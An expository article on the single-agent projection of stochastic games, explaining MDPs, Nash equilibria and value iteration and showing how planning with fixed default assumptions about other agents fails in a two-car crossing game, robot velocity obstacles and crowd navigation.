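# The single-agent projection of a stochastic game, and how planning in it fails

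## Stochastic games and the cost of planning in them

A stochastic game is a mathematical model of several agents acting in a shared world. At each step they all act at once, and their combined actions, usually along with chance, determine each agent's reward and the next state of the world. *On the complexity of computing Markov perfect equilibrium in general-sum stochastic games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2022) describes how researchers have used the model for advertising, pricing, fisheries and game-playing programs. It also fits warehouse robots and driverless cars.

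Planning well in a stochastic game is hard because what is good for one agent depends on what the others are about to do. A common shortcut is to assume that every other agent follows a fixed routine, such as standing still, and to plan in the simpler one-agent problem that results, called the agent's single-agent projection. Comparing this problem with the full game shows how much computation the shortcut saves.

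### One agent

The standard model of a single agent is the Markov decision process (MDP). The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) illustrates it with a Mars rover that has collected samples and must bring them to its base. The rover's situation at any moment is the *state*. The rover can be at the start, at one of two sites along the way, at the base, stuck, or destroyed, and the process stops in the last three states. In the other states, the rover picks an *action*, left or right. A *transition function* gives the probability of each next state for each state and action, and a *reward* is a number that the agent collects at each step. The last part of the model is the *initial distribution*, which gives the probability of starting in each state.

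Going right from the start takes the rover down a steep slope. Half the time it reaches the base, for a reward of 10, and half the time it falls off a cliff, for a reward of −10. Going left begins a longer route past both sites. Each leg to a site gives a reward of −1 and reaching the base still gives 10, but with a probability of about 0.3 the rover gets stuck on rocky ground, for a reward of −3. The expected total reward is 0 for the steep route and more than 4 for the long one, so the rover should go left.

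"Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. If the past matters, as it would for a rover with a draining battery, the state has to include the relevant part of it (the charge). Because of this restriction, a *policy*, the agent's rule for acting, can be a lookup from states to actions, or to probabilities of actions, with no memory of earlier states.

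Most versions of the model also discount later rewards. The *discount factor* $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward that arrives $t$ steps from now is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 10 is worth 10 now, 9 at the next step and 8.1 at the one after. This discount can represent either impatience or a one-in-ten chance that the process ends after any given step; the arithmetic is the same. The *return* is the discounted sum of all rewards, and the *value* of a state under a policy is the agent's expected return from that state onward.

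An optimal policy reaches the highest possible value in every state. Those highest values, written $V^*$, satisfy the Bellman equation:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{a}\Big[R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s,a,s')\,V^*(s')\Big]$$

Here $R(s,a)$ is the reward for action $a$ in state $s$, and $P(s,a,s')$ is the probability that the next state is $s'$. The value of a state is the reward from the best action plus the discounted average value of the next state, where the best action is the one that maximizes this sum.

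$V^*$ appears on both sides of the equation, but Neyman's *From Markov Chains to Stochastic Games* presents the classical proof that the equation has exactly one solution. Applying the right-hand side to any two guesses at the values multiplies the largest gap between them by at most $\gamma$. Repeating this step therefore brings every guess closer to the same solution, and at $\gamma = 0.9$ it takes 44 rounds to reduce the error to below one per cent of its initial size. Choosing an action that attains the maximum in each state then gives a deterministic policy that is optimal from every starting state.

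### Several agents

Lloyd Shapley introduced the model with several agents in a short paper, *Stochastic Games* (1953). Solan and Vieille, in their own *Stochastic games* (2015), credit him with the first general dynamic model of a game, that is, the first in which the players' choices change the situation they will face next. Shapley's version had two players with directly opposed interests, and, as *On Nonterminating Stochastic Games* notes, play in it was certain to end at some point. Later work dropped both restrictions. The definition in current use, here in the form that Fernandez, Probine and colleagues give in *Social Laws for Multi-agent Coordination in Stochastic Environments* (2026), has seven parts:

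- a set $N$ of agents;
- a set $S$ of states;
- for each agent $i$, a set $A^i$ of actions;
- an initial distribution $I$ over the states;
- for each agent $i$, a reward function $R^i$;
- a transition function $P$;
- a discount factor $\gamma$.

A stochastic game replaces the single action of an MDP with a *joint action*, the list of what all the agents do in that step. The transition function and every agent's reward function take the whole list as input, so an agent's reward can depend on another agent's move. A stochastic game with one agent is an MDP, and one with a single state and a discount factor of 0 is a one-shot game like rock-paper-scissors.

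The agents in a stochastic game can be enemies, partners or neither, depending on the reward functions. Fernandez and colleagues consider agents that are neither, which have their own tasks but can get in each other's way.

### The crossing game

For example, two cars, A and B, come to a crossing on different roads, and the crossing has room for one car at a time. Each car is either Before the crossing or Through it, and both start Before. In every step, a car that is still Before chooses Go or Wait. A car that goes alone gets 10 and is Through, after which it takes no more actions and no longer affects the other car. If both go in the same step, they crash, the game ends, and each gets −100. A car that waits gets 0. The discount factor is 0.9.

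Apart from the cars' own choices the game contains no chance, so each joint action has one certain result. From the start there are four:

| Car A | Car B | A gets | B gets | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | Wait | 10 | 0 | A is Through; B is still Before, with the crossing to itself |
| Wait | Go | 0 | 10 | B is Through; A is still Before, with the crossing to itself |
| Wait | Wait | 0 | 0 | Nothing changes, and both choose again |
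| Go | Go | −100 | −100 | The cars crash and the game ends |

In the first row, B can go in the next step. It then receives its 10 points one step late, which makes them worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$ from the start of the game. If both cars wait once and B then goes while A keeps waiting, B's total is also 9; a further step of waiting reduces it to 8.1. Giving way therefore loses a car only 1 point, while going at the same time as the other car leaves it 109 points worse off than letting the other car pass.

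### Best response and Nash equilibrium

A can't work out its best move from the Bellman equation and the rules of the game alone. To calculate the value of Go, it needs the probability of a crash, which depends on B's policy, and the rules don't specify that policy. If B waits in this step, A should go, because going is worth 10 and waiting is worth at most 9. If B goes, A should wait, because waiting is worth 9 and going is worth −100.

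A *best response* is a policy that is optimal for one agent given what the others do. If A knows B's policy, and that policy depends only on the current state, finding a best response is no harder than solving an MDP. Neyman points out that, from A's side, another player with a fixed rule is equivalent to a part of the environment with known probabilities.

Suppose B goes with the same probability $q$ in every step until it is Through. If A goes at once, it gets 10 with probability $1-q$ and −100 with probability $q$, which averages to $10 - 110q$. If A instead waits until B has passed and then goes, its value $W$ satisfies $W = 9q + 0.9(1-q)W$, so $W = 9q/(0.1 + 0.9q)$. At $q = 0.05$ going at once is better, 4.5 against about 3.1. At $q = 0.1$ it is much worse, −1 against about 4.7. Waiting becomes better when $q$ exceeds roughly 0.059.

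But B faces the same question about A. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of policies, one for each agent, in which every policy is a best response to all the others, so no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. In stochastic games, this must usually hold from every state, not only from the start. Deng and colleagues call this stricter version a Markov perfect equilibrium. They credit the proof that one always exists to Shapley for two players with opposed interests, and later to Fink for any number of players and any rewards.

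A stochastic game can have more than one equilibrium. The crossing game has three in which the cars' policies depend only on the state. In one, A goes first and B follows a step later, for payoffs of 10 and 9. In another, B goes first. In the third, each car goes with probability 0.059 at every step until one of them moves, which makes the other indifferent between going and waiting. Each car's expected payoff is then only about 3.5. Most of the loss comes from waiting at the crossing, and about three games in a hundred end in a crash. This is still an equilibrium because neither car can do better by changing only its own policy. The definition of equilibrium does not determine which of the three the drivers should expect.

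### How the problem grows

With two cars and two moves, the game can be solved in a page of arithmetic. Adding agents makes planning harder because the number of joint actions is the product of the sizes of all the action sets. Suppose each agent is a robot on a grid that can move north, south, east or west or stay where it is. One robot has 5 actions to compare in each state, two robots have 25 joint actions, three have 125, and ten have $5^{10} = 9{,}765{,}625$. A program that evaluates a million joint actions per second would need almost ten seconds to check all the options for ten robots once in one state, and a planner has to do this for every state, many times.

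The states tend to multiply as well. Ten cars that can each be Before or Through already make 1,024 combinations.

Albrecht and colleagues add that the number of joint actions need not grow exponentially in every model, but it does when each added agent chooses its own action, as robots and cars normally do. They report that early work on learning in such games often used only two agents to avoid this problem, and that experiments with deep learning still commonly use between two and ten. Fernandez and colleagues note that planning can become exponentially harder as the number of agents grows, even when the outcome of every action is certain.

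Faster computers would help with size, up to a point, but they would not remove the second difficulty, which is that the ten robots have separate reward functions, so there is no single quantity to maximise. Each robot's maximum depends on the others' policies, which depend in turn on their own maxima. If one controller steered all ten robots and maximised only the sum of their rewards, the game would be an MDP with an enormous action set, and the Bellman equation would still apply.

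Deng and colleagues proved that finding even an approximate Markov perfect equilibrium, in which no agent could gain more than a small amount by deviating, is PPAD-complete. This places it among the hardest problems in PPAD, a class of problems that are certain to have a solution but for which nobody has found an algorithm that stays fast as the problem grows. By contrast, a finite MDP can be solved in time that grows only polynomially with the number of states and actions. Finding the equilibrium is this hard even with two agents and one state, so the difficulty doesn't depend on having many agents or a long horizon. Deng and colleagues also cite earlier work by Zinkevich and colleagues, who showed that methods that repeatedly apply an update, which work well for one agent, cannot in general find such equilibria when the agents' interests are neither identical nor opposed.

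PPAD-completeness concerns only the worst case, and many particular games are easy, including the crossing. The theorem also shows that equilibria are no harder to compute, in this sense, in stochastic games than in one-shot games. It does not offset the growth in joint actions, however. The input to the problem is the complete game, with a transition probability for every joint action in every state, so for ten robots the description is vast before any search for an equilibrium begins.

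Both difficulties arise because the other agents are free to choose their actions. If one robot takes the policies of the other nine as given, it again has only 5 actions to consider in each state, and its Bellman equation has a single maximum.

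## Building the projection and solving it

A planner seldom knows the other agents' policies, so it has to assume some. Fernandez and colleagues assign every agent $i$ a *default policy* $\pi_d^i$, which the other agents assume it will follow. The default is often a *noop*, the action of doing nothing, in every state. Their definition also allows any other deterministic policy that depends only on the state. This excludes "wait for two steps, then go" unless the state includes a count of the steps.

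### From the game to an MDP

To build the projection for agent $i$, the planner takes the game's transition function and fills in every other agent's action with the one that its default policy prescribes in the current state. Only agent $i$'s own action remains open. Fernandez and colleagues define the result, the *single-agent projection* $\Pi_i$, as the MDP

$$\Pi_i = \langle S, A^i, I, R^i, P|_i, \gamma \rangle$$

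with the transition function

$$P|_i(s,a,s') := P\big(s, (a, d_{-i}(s)), s'\big)$$

Here $d_{-i}(s)$ denotes the actions that the default policies of all agents except $i$ prescribe in state $s$. Together with agent $i$'s action $a$, they form a joint action. The projection keeps the game's states, initial distribution and discount factor.

The definition also carries the reward function $R^i$ over unchanged, which leaves a gap. In the game, $R^i$ depends on the whole joint action, whereas the reward in an MDP can depend only on the state and the agent's own action. When Fernandez and colleagues write out the Bellman equation of the projection, the reward appears as $R^i(s,a)$, with a single action, so the defaults must already be in it. The explicit version is

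$$R|_i(s,a) := R^i\big(s, (a, d_{-i}(s))\big)$$

The textbook chapter *Sequential Problems* makes both substitutions in its method for computing a best response. So does Farina (2024) in the MIT lecture notes *Markov (aka stochastic) games*.

Forgetting the second substitution can change the plan. Suppose a programmer fixes car B to Wait in the transition function of the crossing game but computes A's reward for Go as the average over B's two moves. Go would then be worth $(10 - 100)/2 = -45$, and A would wait forever even though B never moves.

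If the other agents follow fixed policies that depend only on the state, an optimal policy of this MDP is a best response to them. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) states this as a proposition. The construction therefore adds no error. If the model of the game is right and the agent still does worse on average than it planned, some other agent has departed from its default. The proposition also covers random policies, for which it averages the transitions and rewards over the others' possible actions. The expression $10 - 110q$ for going at once, when B goes with probability $q$, was such an average. If the others' policies depend on a memory that agent $i$ cannot observe, the result is a partially observable MDP, in which the agent must act without knowing the full state. Such problems are considerably harder to solve.

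### The crossing game for one car

Let the default of both cars be Wait. Of the four joint actions at the start of the game, A's projection keeps only the two in which B waits. A then faces this problem:

| State | If A goes | If A waits | Optimal value | Optimal action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars Before | 10, and A is Through | 0, and nothing changes | 10 | Go |
| A Before, B Through | 10, and A is Through | 0, and nothing changes | 10 | Go |
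| A Through | – | – | 0 | None to take |
| Crashed | – | – | 0 | None to take |

Waiting only delays the 10 points, so Go is the only optimal action wherever A has a choice. B's projection is the same with A and B swapped.

The −100 penalty for a crash does not appear in A's problem, because a crash happens only when both cars go. A's projection would be the same whether the penalty were one point or a million.

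Fernandez and colleagues call the expected return of an optimal policy in the projection the agent's *guaranteed utility*:

$$E_i := \mathbb{E}_{s_0 \sim I}\, V^*_{\Pi_i}(s_0)$$

$E$ is the average of the optimal values of the possible starting states, weighted by their probabilities. The crossing game always starts with both cars Before, so $E = 10$ for each car. Fernandez and colleagues acknowledge that the name is misleading, because whether an agent gets this amount can depend on what the others do. They use $E$ as a benchmark for α-robustness, which measures how much of $E$ each agent keeps when everyone plans this way.

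An agent can also collect more than $E$. For example, if one robot stands in the only exit and its default is to stay there, the robot behind it has a low $E$ but will collect more if the first robot drives off.

### Value iteration

For larger problems, a common way to find the optimal values is *value iteration*, which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) describes as repeatedly applying the Bellman equation to an estimate. In each round, the program computes the right-hand side of the equation for every state using the current estimate, and the result becomes that state's new value. When the values have almost stopped changing, the program uses them to choose the best action in each state.

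In the crossing game, suppose the first guess is that the start is worth 50, while the states in which A is Through are correctly set to 0. In the first round, the estimate is 10 for Go and $0.9 \times 50 = 45$ for Wait, so the value of the start falls to 45. In the second round, it falls to 40.5. Wait has the higher estimate for fifteen rounds. In the sixteenth, its estimate drops to about 9.3, below the 10 for Go, so the value of the start becomes 10 and stays there.

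The number of rounds depends heavily on the discount factor. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) gives a small problem about when to replace an engine, in which bringing the error in the values below 0.01 takes 6 rounds at $\gamma = 0.5$, 59 at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 847 at $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount factor that Fernandez and colleagues use in their experiments. The best actions can settle much sooner than the values, and in the engine problem they stop changing after the second round.

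For planning, one optimal policy is enough. To find out what an agent might do if it plans optimally, one needs all of them. Fernandez and colleagues therefore record, for each state, the set of all actions that attain the maximum:

$$A^{i,*}(s) = \arg\max_{a \in A^i}\Big[R|_i(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P|_i(s,a,s')\,V^*_{\Pi_i}(s')\Big]$$

In the crossing game this set is {Go} at the start. The set is larger when several actions tie for best. A robot crossing an empty ten-by-ten grid from the north-west corner to the south-east corner, with the same cost for every step, can take any of 48,620 shortest routes. Its optimal action sets describe all of these with at most two actions per cell, east and south. The choice in one state doesn't restrict the choice in another, so every policy that picks only from these sets, at random or otherwise, is optimal.

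The reverse does not quite hold, because a policy can have the highest return from the start and still choose a bad action in a state it never reaches. In A's projection B never gets Through, so planning to wait forever in the state where B is Through would not lower A's return from the start. Fernandez and colleagues exclude such policies by assuming that every agent takes an optimal action in every state. The assumption matters because the other agents' real moves can lead to states that are unreachable in the projection.

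Value iteration stops after a finite number of rounds, and computers round their numbers, so the computed values of two tied actions can differ slightly. To avoid losing one of them, Fernandez and colleagues keep every action that could be optimal given the possible error. If every computed value is within $\tau$ of the true one, their rule keeps each action whose computed value is at most $(1+\gamma)\tau$ below the state's. The rule never drops an optimal action, but it can keep a worse one. Waiting one step at the crossing loses 1 point, so with accurate values the rule excludes Wait at $\tau = 0.5$ but counts it as optimal at $\tau = 0.6$.

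### How much computation it saves

In each state, the planner compares $|A^i|$ actions, while the full game has $|A^1| \cdot \ldots \cdot |A^{|N|}|$ joint actions. For the ten robots with five moves each, this reduces the number of options by a factor of almost two million.

The projection has as many states as the original game. Ten robots on a grid of 100 cells have $100^{10} = 10^{20}$ joint positions, and excluding those in which two robots share a cell still leaves about $6 \times 10^{19}$. A computer that updated a billion states per second would need more than three thousand years for one round of value iteration over all $10^{20}$. MDPs can be solved in polynomial time, but this helps little because the number of states grows exponentially with the number of robots. Garrido-Merchán makes the same point about joint actions, whose number also grows exponentially with the number of agents.

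A planner can avoid most of these states by planning only from the present one. If the other nine robots stand still, the planner's robot can reach at most the 91 cells they don't occupy without a collision, so the problem is tiny. However, its solution covers only one arrangement of the other robots. The planner has to set up and solve a new problem whenever one of them moves, which in the worst case is at every step. Replanning is often practical, but it doesn't produce a complete policy that someone could inspect in advance.

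Part of the saving also comes from the defaults being deterministic, so the planner needs only one lookup for each of the other agents. If the defaults were random, the planner would have to average over the joint actions of the other nine robots, which could mean $5^9 = 1{,}953{,}125$ combinations for each state and each of its own actions. It would do this only once, before value iteration begins, but the number of combinations would still grow exponentially with the number of agents.

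### A policy over joint states

The projection has the same states as the whole game, so the plan depends on where every robot is. A robot following the plan looks up its action from its own position and the current positions of the other nine. If another robot blocks the corridor ahead, the plan is to take a detour, but this may change to going straight on if that robot then moves aside.

The robot therefore reacts to the others' movements but never anticipates them. The values in every state are computed as if all the others follow their defaults from then on. With a noop default, another robot that has moved in each of the last twenty steps is treated as stationary from now on. Adding its speed to the state would not help by itself, since a noop default doesn't depend on speed either.

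An agent that does nothing still takes up space and can block other agents. Fernandez and colleagues tested their method on grids with two agents, and in one task the agents had to exchange corners. If both had started on the grid with a noop default, each agent's destination would have been permanently occupied by the other in its projection. The researchers avoided this by starting each agent outside the grid, with a "drop in" action that puts it on its first cell. An agent that does nothing never drops in, so in the other's projection the grid is empty and every route is open.

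### The STRIPS version

Fernandez and colleagues took the projection from earlier work on classical planning, where the outcome of each action is certain and the agent tries to reach a goal rather than collect rewards. Karpas, Shleyfman and Tennenholtz (2017), in *Automated Verification of Social Law Robustness in STRIPS*, used it to check social laws, which are restrictions that keep agents from interfering with each other. Karpas is an author of both papers.

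STRIPS is a planning language that dates from 1971. A state in it is a set of facts, such as "car A is at the northern entrance" or "the south-east corner is clear". An action has preconditions, the facts that must hold before an agent can take it, and it adds some facts and deletes others. Driving from one location to the next, for instance, requires that the car is at the first and that the second is clear. In the multi-agent version that Karpas and colleagues use, all agents share a set of facts $F$ and an initial state $I$, and each agent has its own actions $A_i$ and its own goal $G_i$. The projection for agent $i$ is then

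$$\Pi_i = \langle F, A_i, I, G_i \rangle$$

It keeps every fact about the world, including those about the other agents, and drops the other agents' actions and goals.

This definition contains no default policy. In STRIPS the world changes only when some agent acts, so deleting an agent's actions is enough to make it stand still. In a stochastic game all agents act at every step, and the transition function is undefined for an incomplete joint action. The stochastic version therefore has to specify what the other agents do, and the modeller can choose something other than a noop.

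The plans also differ. In the STRIPS version, each agent commits in advance to a fixed sequence of actions, whereas a policy in a stochastic game reacts to the state at every step and can wait by choosing a noop. When the agents execute their STRIPS plans, a scheduler picks one agent at a time to act, and Karpas and colleagues assume the most damaging order. An agent can react only by waiting, and only for preconditions that the designer has marked for waiting. If any other precondition of its next action is false, the agent fails. Karpas and colleagues chose this restricted form because planning for everything the other agents might do would be intractable.

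Rewards also narrow the set of solutions. In STRIPS, any sequence of actions that reaches the goal is a solution, even one with pointless detours, while in the stochastic version only the policies with the highest return are optimal. A STRIPS projection has no $E$. It is either solvable or unsolvable, and an unsolvable projection can reveal that an agent depends on others. Karpas and colleagues adapted benchmarks from a planning competition by giving each agent separate goals, and removed every problem in which some agent could not reach its goal alone. Only three complete groups of problems and six single problems from two other groups remained. Such dependence was to be expected because the benchmarks came from cooperative planning, but it shows that some tasks have no useful projection.

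### What the projection leaves out

The projection leaves out the other agents' goals. A's problem at the crossing is the same whether B is a commuter who gets 10 points for crossing or an empty parked car. In the full game, A could infer that a car that gains by crossing is unlikely to wait forever.

The projection also leaves out how the other agents respond to the planner. In the full game, if A waits, B may cross, after which the road is free. In the projection, B's default is Wait, so A's waiting has no effect on B and only delays A's reward. A therefore has no reason to let anyone pass.

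The defaults also stay fixed while real agents learn. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, notes that each agent's transition probabilities depend on the other agents' policies, which often change and which the agent typically doesn't know. To each agent, the rules of the world then seem to change even if the world itself doesn't. Garrido-Merchán adds that when all agents learn at once, the condition for the exact reduction to an MDP never holds. The solution of the Bellman equation changes with the others' policies, and the standard guarantee that learning converges no longer applies.

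The projection also omits uncertainty about the others' policies. If B goes with a constant probability per step, A should go first only if that probability is at most about 0.059. The projection sets it to zero. The planner can't tell from the solution how far B could depart from its default before Go became a mistake, so a plan that tolerates large errors can have the same $E$ as one that fails after a small error.

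Finally, the other agents may be planning in the same way. In A's projection B waits, and in B's projection A waits, but the optimal plan in each is to go, so each car's plan contradicts the other's assumption. Both assumptions could be correct only if each agent's default were optimal in its own projection. The defaults would then be best responses to each other, and so form a Nash equilibrium. Two cars that always wait are not in equilibrium, because either could gain 10 points by going.

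## How the plan fails under different assumptions about the others

When each car plans in its projection with Wait as the other's default action, both enter the crossing together and each gets −100 instead of the 10 points it expected. Fernandez and colleagues warn of the same failure in autonomous vehicles that each assume the others won't move.

Suppose each car makes the more cautious assumption that the other always goes. In A's projection, B enters the crossing in the first step whatever A does, so A crashes if it goes, whereas letting B pass is worth 9 points. B's projection is the same with the cars swapped, so both wait. They remain in the state "both Before", where the policy prescribes Wait again. At every step each car expects 9 points, but neither ever gets any. This is a *deadlock*, in which every agent waits for another and none moves.

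The problem persists over time because A's policy maps states to actions, and the state does not record how long B has been standing there. If A replans after a hundred steps, it gets the same plan and the same forecast of 9 points.

A third default is that the others keep doing what they are doing now. Isele, Nakhaei and Fujimura (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles*, describe a simple rule of this kind for a car at a junction without signals: predict where every vehicle will be, wait if the prediction contains a collision, and otherwise go. In their own experiments they predicted the other cars by assuming constant velocity. Now let two cars with this rule roll up to the crossing. Each predicts a collision, so both stop. Each then sees a stationary car, predicts that it will stay stationary, and goes. They crash one step later than with the first default. (To express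 this in the crossing game, the state has to record each car's last move.)

In the experiments of Isele and colleagues, the car met simulated traffic that followed a standard model of human driving, not other cars that planned as it did. Its predictions included a margin for error that grew with the time ahead, and it learned two styles of crossing without a collision. So a constant-velocity default can work well when the other vehicles do not plan in the same way.

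The table shows what happens at the crossing when both cars use the same default. The last two rows use random defaults, with the values worked out earlier.

| Both cars assume that the other | Plan | Each expects | Each gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| always waits | Go | 10 | −100 |
| always goes | Wait until the other has passed | 9 | 0 |
| repeats its last move, and both were standing | Go | 10 | −100 |
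| repeats its last move, and both were rolling | Wait, then go | 9 | −90 |
| goes with probability 0.05 per step | Go | 4.5 | −100 |
| goes with probability 0.1 per step | Wait until the other has passed | 4.7 | 0 |

None of these defaults works, and no refinement of them would, because the two cars are in mirrored positions and run the same calculation. If that calculation has a single best answer, both cars get it, so they either both go or both wait. The only exception among the random defaults is a single probability, about 0.059, at which Go and Wait tie and the outcome depends on how each car breaks the tie.

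The cars do better here when they make different assumptions than when they make the same one. If A assumes that B waits and B assumes that A goes, then A goes at once and scores 10 points, and B follows a step later and scores 9. Both assumptions are correct, and the two plans form one of the game's equilibria. But a better forecast can't determine which car should make which assumption, so the cars need something like a traffic rule to settle it.

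### Two robots meeting head-on

In the crossing game, a car can't undo a decision to go. Robots that replan several times a second can correct a bad choice before they collide, and their alternation between stopping and going becomes a zigzag.

Many navigation methods treat another robot as an obstacle that keeps its present velocity. *Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles for Real-Time Multi-Agent Navigation* (van den Berg, Lin and Manocha, 2008) builds on one such method, by Fiorini and Shiller. That method uses the *velocity obstacle* $VO^A_B(v_B)$, the set of velocities at which robot A would eventually hit robot B if B kept its velocity $v_B$. In each planning cycle, A picks a velocity outside this set, preferably one that leads towards its goal.

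For example, suppose that two round robots, each a metre across, are ten metres apart and heading straight for each other, each moving at one metre per second. They would meet in about five seconds. To pass, they need their centres to be a metre apart sideways by then, so they have to separate sideways at about 0.2 metres per second.

In the first cycle, A assumes that B will keep going straight, so A veers to its right at 0.2, which is enough to avoid a collision. B does the same to its own right, so they separate at 0.4, twice as fast as necessary. In the second cycle, each sees the other moving aside at 0.2, which is enough on its own, so both straighten out. In the third cycle, they are on a collision course again.

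This oscillation doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Whether the robots collide depends on both velocities, not on which robot is planning, so $v_A$ lies in $VO^A_B(v_B)$ exactly when $v_B$ lies in $VO^B_A(v_A)$. Suppose both robots are on a collision course and switch at the same moment to new velocities $v'_A$ and $v'_B$. B chose $v'_B$ because it is safe against A's old velocity $v_A$. By symmetry, $v_A$ is safe against $v'_B$, so A finds its old course clear, and likewise for B. If both prefer their old courses, which led directly to their goals, both return to them.

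Van den Berg and colleagues distinguish this oscillation from the "reciprocal dance," in which two people in a corridor keep stepping in front of each other because they haven't agreed on which side to pass. The robots oscillate even when they have chosen compatible sides, because each makes the full correction and then detects that the other has made it too.

The repair is for each robot to make half of the correction. Its new velocity is the average of its current velocity and a velocity outside the other's velocity obstacle. The set it must avoid is then the *reciprocal velocity obstacle*:

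$$RVO^A_B(v_B, v_A) = \{\, v'_A \mid 2v'_A - v_A \in VO^A_B(v_B) \,\}$$

In the example, each robot now veers at 0.1, so they separate at the required 0.2. In the next cycle, A considers going straight again. The formula doubles the candidate's sideways speed and subtracts the current one, giving $2 \times 0 - 0.1 = -0.1$, which means veering left at 0.1. B is veering to its own right, which is A's left, at the same speed, so the two would collide. Going straight therefore remains forbidden, and both robots hold their course.

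Van den Berg and colleagues prove that two robots following this rule do not oscillate, and do not collide if they choose the same side to pass on. Both guarantees hold automatically if each robot picks the permitted velocity closest to its current one. The robots' shares of the correction need not be equal, but they must add up to one. If A makes the whole correction, the rule becomes the original velocity obstacle, which is right for an obstacle that does not react.

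In one simulation, 12 identical discs started on a circle and each headed for the opposite point, so they all met in the middle. With the original velocity obstacles, their paths were chaotic and full of oscillations. With the reciprocal version, the paths were smooth and no discs collided. In another test, four groups of 25 agents swapped corners through narrow passages, and all the agents arrived.

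The proof covers only pairs of robots, though. In a dense group, the forbidden sets can together cover every velocity that a robot can reach. The program then picks the forbidden velocity with the smallest penalty. The penalty is larger the sooner a collision would come and the further the velocity is from the one the robot prefers. Snape, van den Berg and colleagues later developed the idea further in *Independent Navigation of Multiple Mobile Robots with Hybrid Reciprocal Velocity Obstacles*, for mobile robots that act without communication or central control.

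Shared avoidance still assumes that the others will do their part, and in these tests they did because every disc ran the same program. Trautman and Patel, in *Real Time Crowd Navigation From First Principles of Probability Theory*, report a trial of the method among pedestrians. The robot behaved erratically and did not respond to a lone person walking straight at it. They attribute this mainly to noise in the pedestrian tracking, but add that people do not choose their velocities the way the method prescribes.

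### The freezing robot

People change speed and direction, so a robot among them needs a better forecast than constant velocity. According to Trautman's *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017), in nearly every pre-2010 study of robots navigating among people, the robot first forecast where the people would go and then planned its route using that forecast. However detailed, such a forecast serves as a default policy, because in the plan the people walk as predicted whatever the robot does.

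In a dense crowd this leads to the *freezing robot problem*. Every route forward looks unsafe, so the robot stops or makes large detours, although a passable route usually exists. Trautman and Krause, in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010), argued that researchers had misidentified the cause.

The accepted explanation was that the forecasts became too uncertain. Suppose the robot knows a pedestrian's sideways speed to within 0.3 metres per second in either direction. The strip the pedestrian might occupy is 0.6 metres wider after one second and 3 metres wider after five, so the forecast for a single person some way ahead is enough to block a corridor 3 metres wide. Researchers therefore worked on more precise models of people, or put an artificial limit on how fast the uncertainty could grow.

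Trautman and Patel reproduce an argument that this can't be enough. Let $f^R$ be a path for the robot, $J$ its expected cost, and $z_{1:T}$ a complete record of the people's movements up to the end of the planning period. No planner that takes those movements as given can have a lower expected cost than

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{f^R} J(f^R \mid z_{1:T})\Big]$$

This is the cost for a robot that knows the entire future before it chooses its path. If people walk shoulder to shoulder, there may still be no gap wide enough for the robot, and the cost is then prohibitive. A planner with less information can't do better, so better forecasts alone can't unfreeze the robot.

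People get through such crowds because they make room for each other. If the gap between two pedestrians is 50 centimetres and the robot is 60 centimetres wide, each has to shift only 5 centimetres. Even a perfect forecast of how they would walk if the robot weren't there would leave out this shift.

A planner can also assume too much cooperation. Trautman and Patel warn that a robot which expects everyone to give way to whatever path it picks would behave as if it controlled the crowd, and could be dangerous. They favour modelling the robot as a member of the crowd, so that its path and the people's paths adjust to each other.

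Trautman's doctoral thesis (2013) tested the two assumptions in 488 runs with a real robot in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology, where people criss-cross between food counters at lunchtime. A run counted as safe if the robot got through the crowd without a collision. Trautman and Patel report that a planner whose forecast ignored the robot was unsafe in 63 per cent of 126 runs, while one that modelled mutual avoidance was unsafe in 19 per cent of 108. A simpler cooperative planner, which didn't use people's likely destinations, was unsafe in 28 per cent of 89.

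The first comparison somewhat overstates the difference because, according to Trautman and Patel's counts at each density, the planner that ignored its own influence had a larger share of its runs in the densest crowds. If the best cooperative planner had faced the same mix of densities and kept its failure rate at each one, it would have been unsafe in about 32 per cent of runs, which is half the other planner's rate rather than a third. This estimate is rough because very few of the cooperative planner's runs took place in the densest crowds. Above 0.8 people per square metre, all the planners consistently failed.

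Six people also steered the robot by remote control, for a total of 85 runs, and did better than the automatic planners at every density, so there must have been routes that the planners missed. But the study measured unsafe runs as well as stops, so it is better evidence against the assumption that people don't respond to the robot than it is evidence that the robot usually freezes.

Dense traffic can freeze a car in the same way. In *Interactive Decision Making for Autonomous Vehicles in Dense Traffic*, Isele (2019) considers a car that must merge into a lane where the gaps are shorter than the car. Forecasts based on constant velocity work well in many driving conditions, he notes, but in such traffic they never contain an opening, so a planner that waits for a sufficient gap may wait indefinitely.

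Isele simulated cars 4.8 metres long and gaps that averaged only 2.4 metres. A car that edged towards the lane and watched whether the driver behind the gap yielded got in after about 15 seconds on average. When the gaps averaged 9.6 metres, it took 4.5 seconds. Isele wrote the rules that the other drivers followed and designed some of them to yield, so the times are weak evidence about real roads. But the simulation shows that a gap missing from the forecast can still open once the car starts to move towards it.

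### A default that blocks the goal

In all these cases, the projection has a sensible solution that fails in the real game. A badly chosen default can also leave the projection with no useful solution.

Fernandez and colleagues use a two-by-two grid as an example. A blue agent starts in the north-west corner and collects a reward of 1 in the south-east corner. A red agent starts in the south-east and collects its reward in the north-west. If they end up in the same cell, they enter a collision state that they can't leave and that gives no reward. All other rewards are zero.

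If the default is a noop, red stands on blue's goal forever in blue's projection. Blue can collect its reward only by entering that cell, where it would collide with red. Every policy therefore has a return of zero, so blue's guaranteed utility is $E = 0$. Red's is zero for the same reason.

Every policy is then worth zero, so every policy is optimal, including walking in circles, standing still, and driving into the other agent. Knowing which policies are optimal therefore gives no guidance. $E$ is also useless as a benchmark, because any fraction of zero is zero, so an outcome in which neither agent ever arrives counts as fully meeting it.

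In the real game, however, both agents can reach their goals in two steps without meeting if they both move clockwise. A rule requiring clockwise movement would ensure this outcome, but $E$ would remain zero under the rule because the default still keeps the other agent in its corner in each projection.

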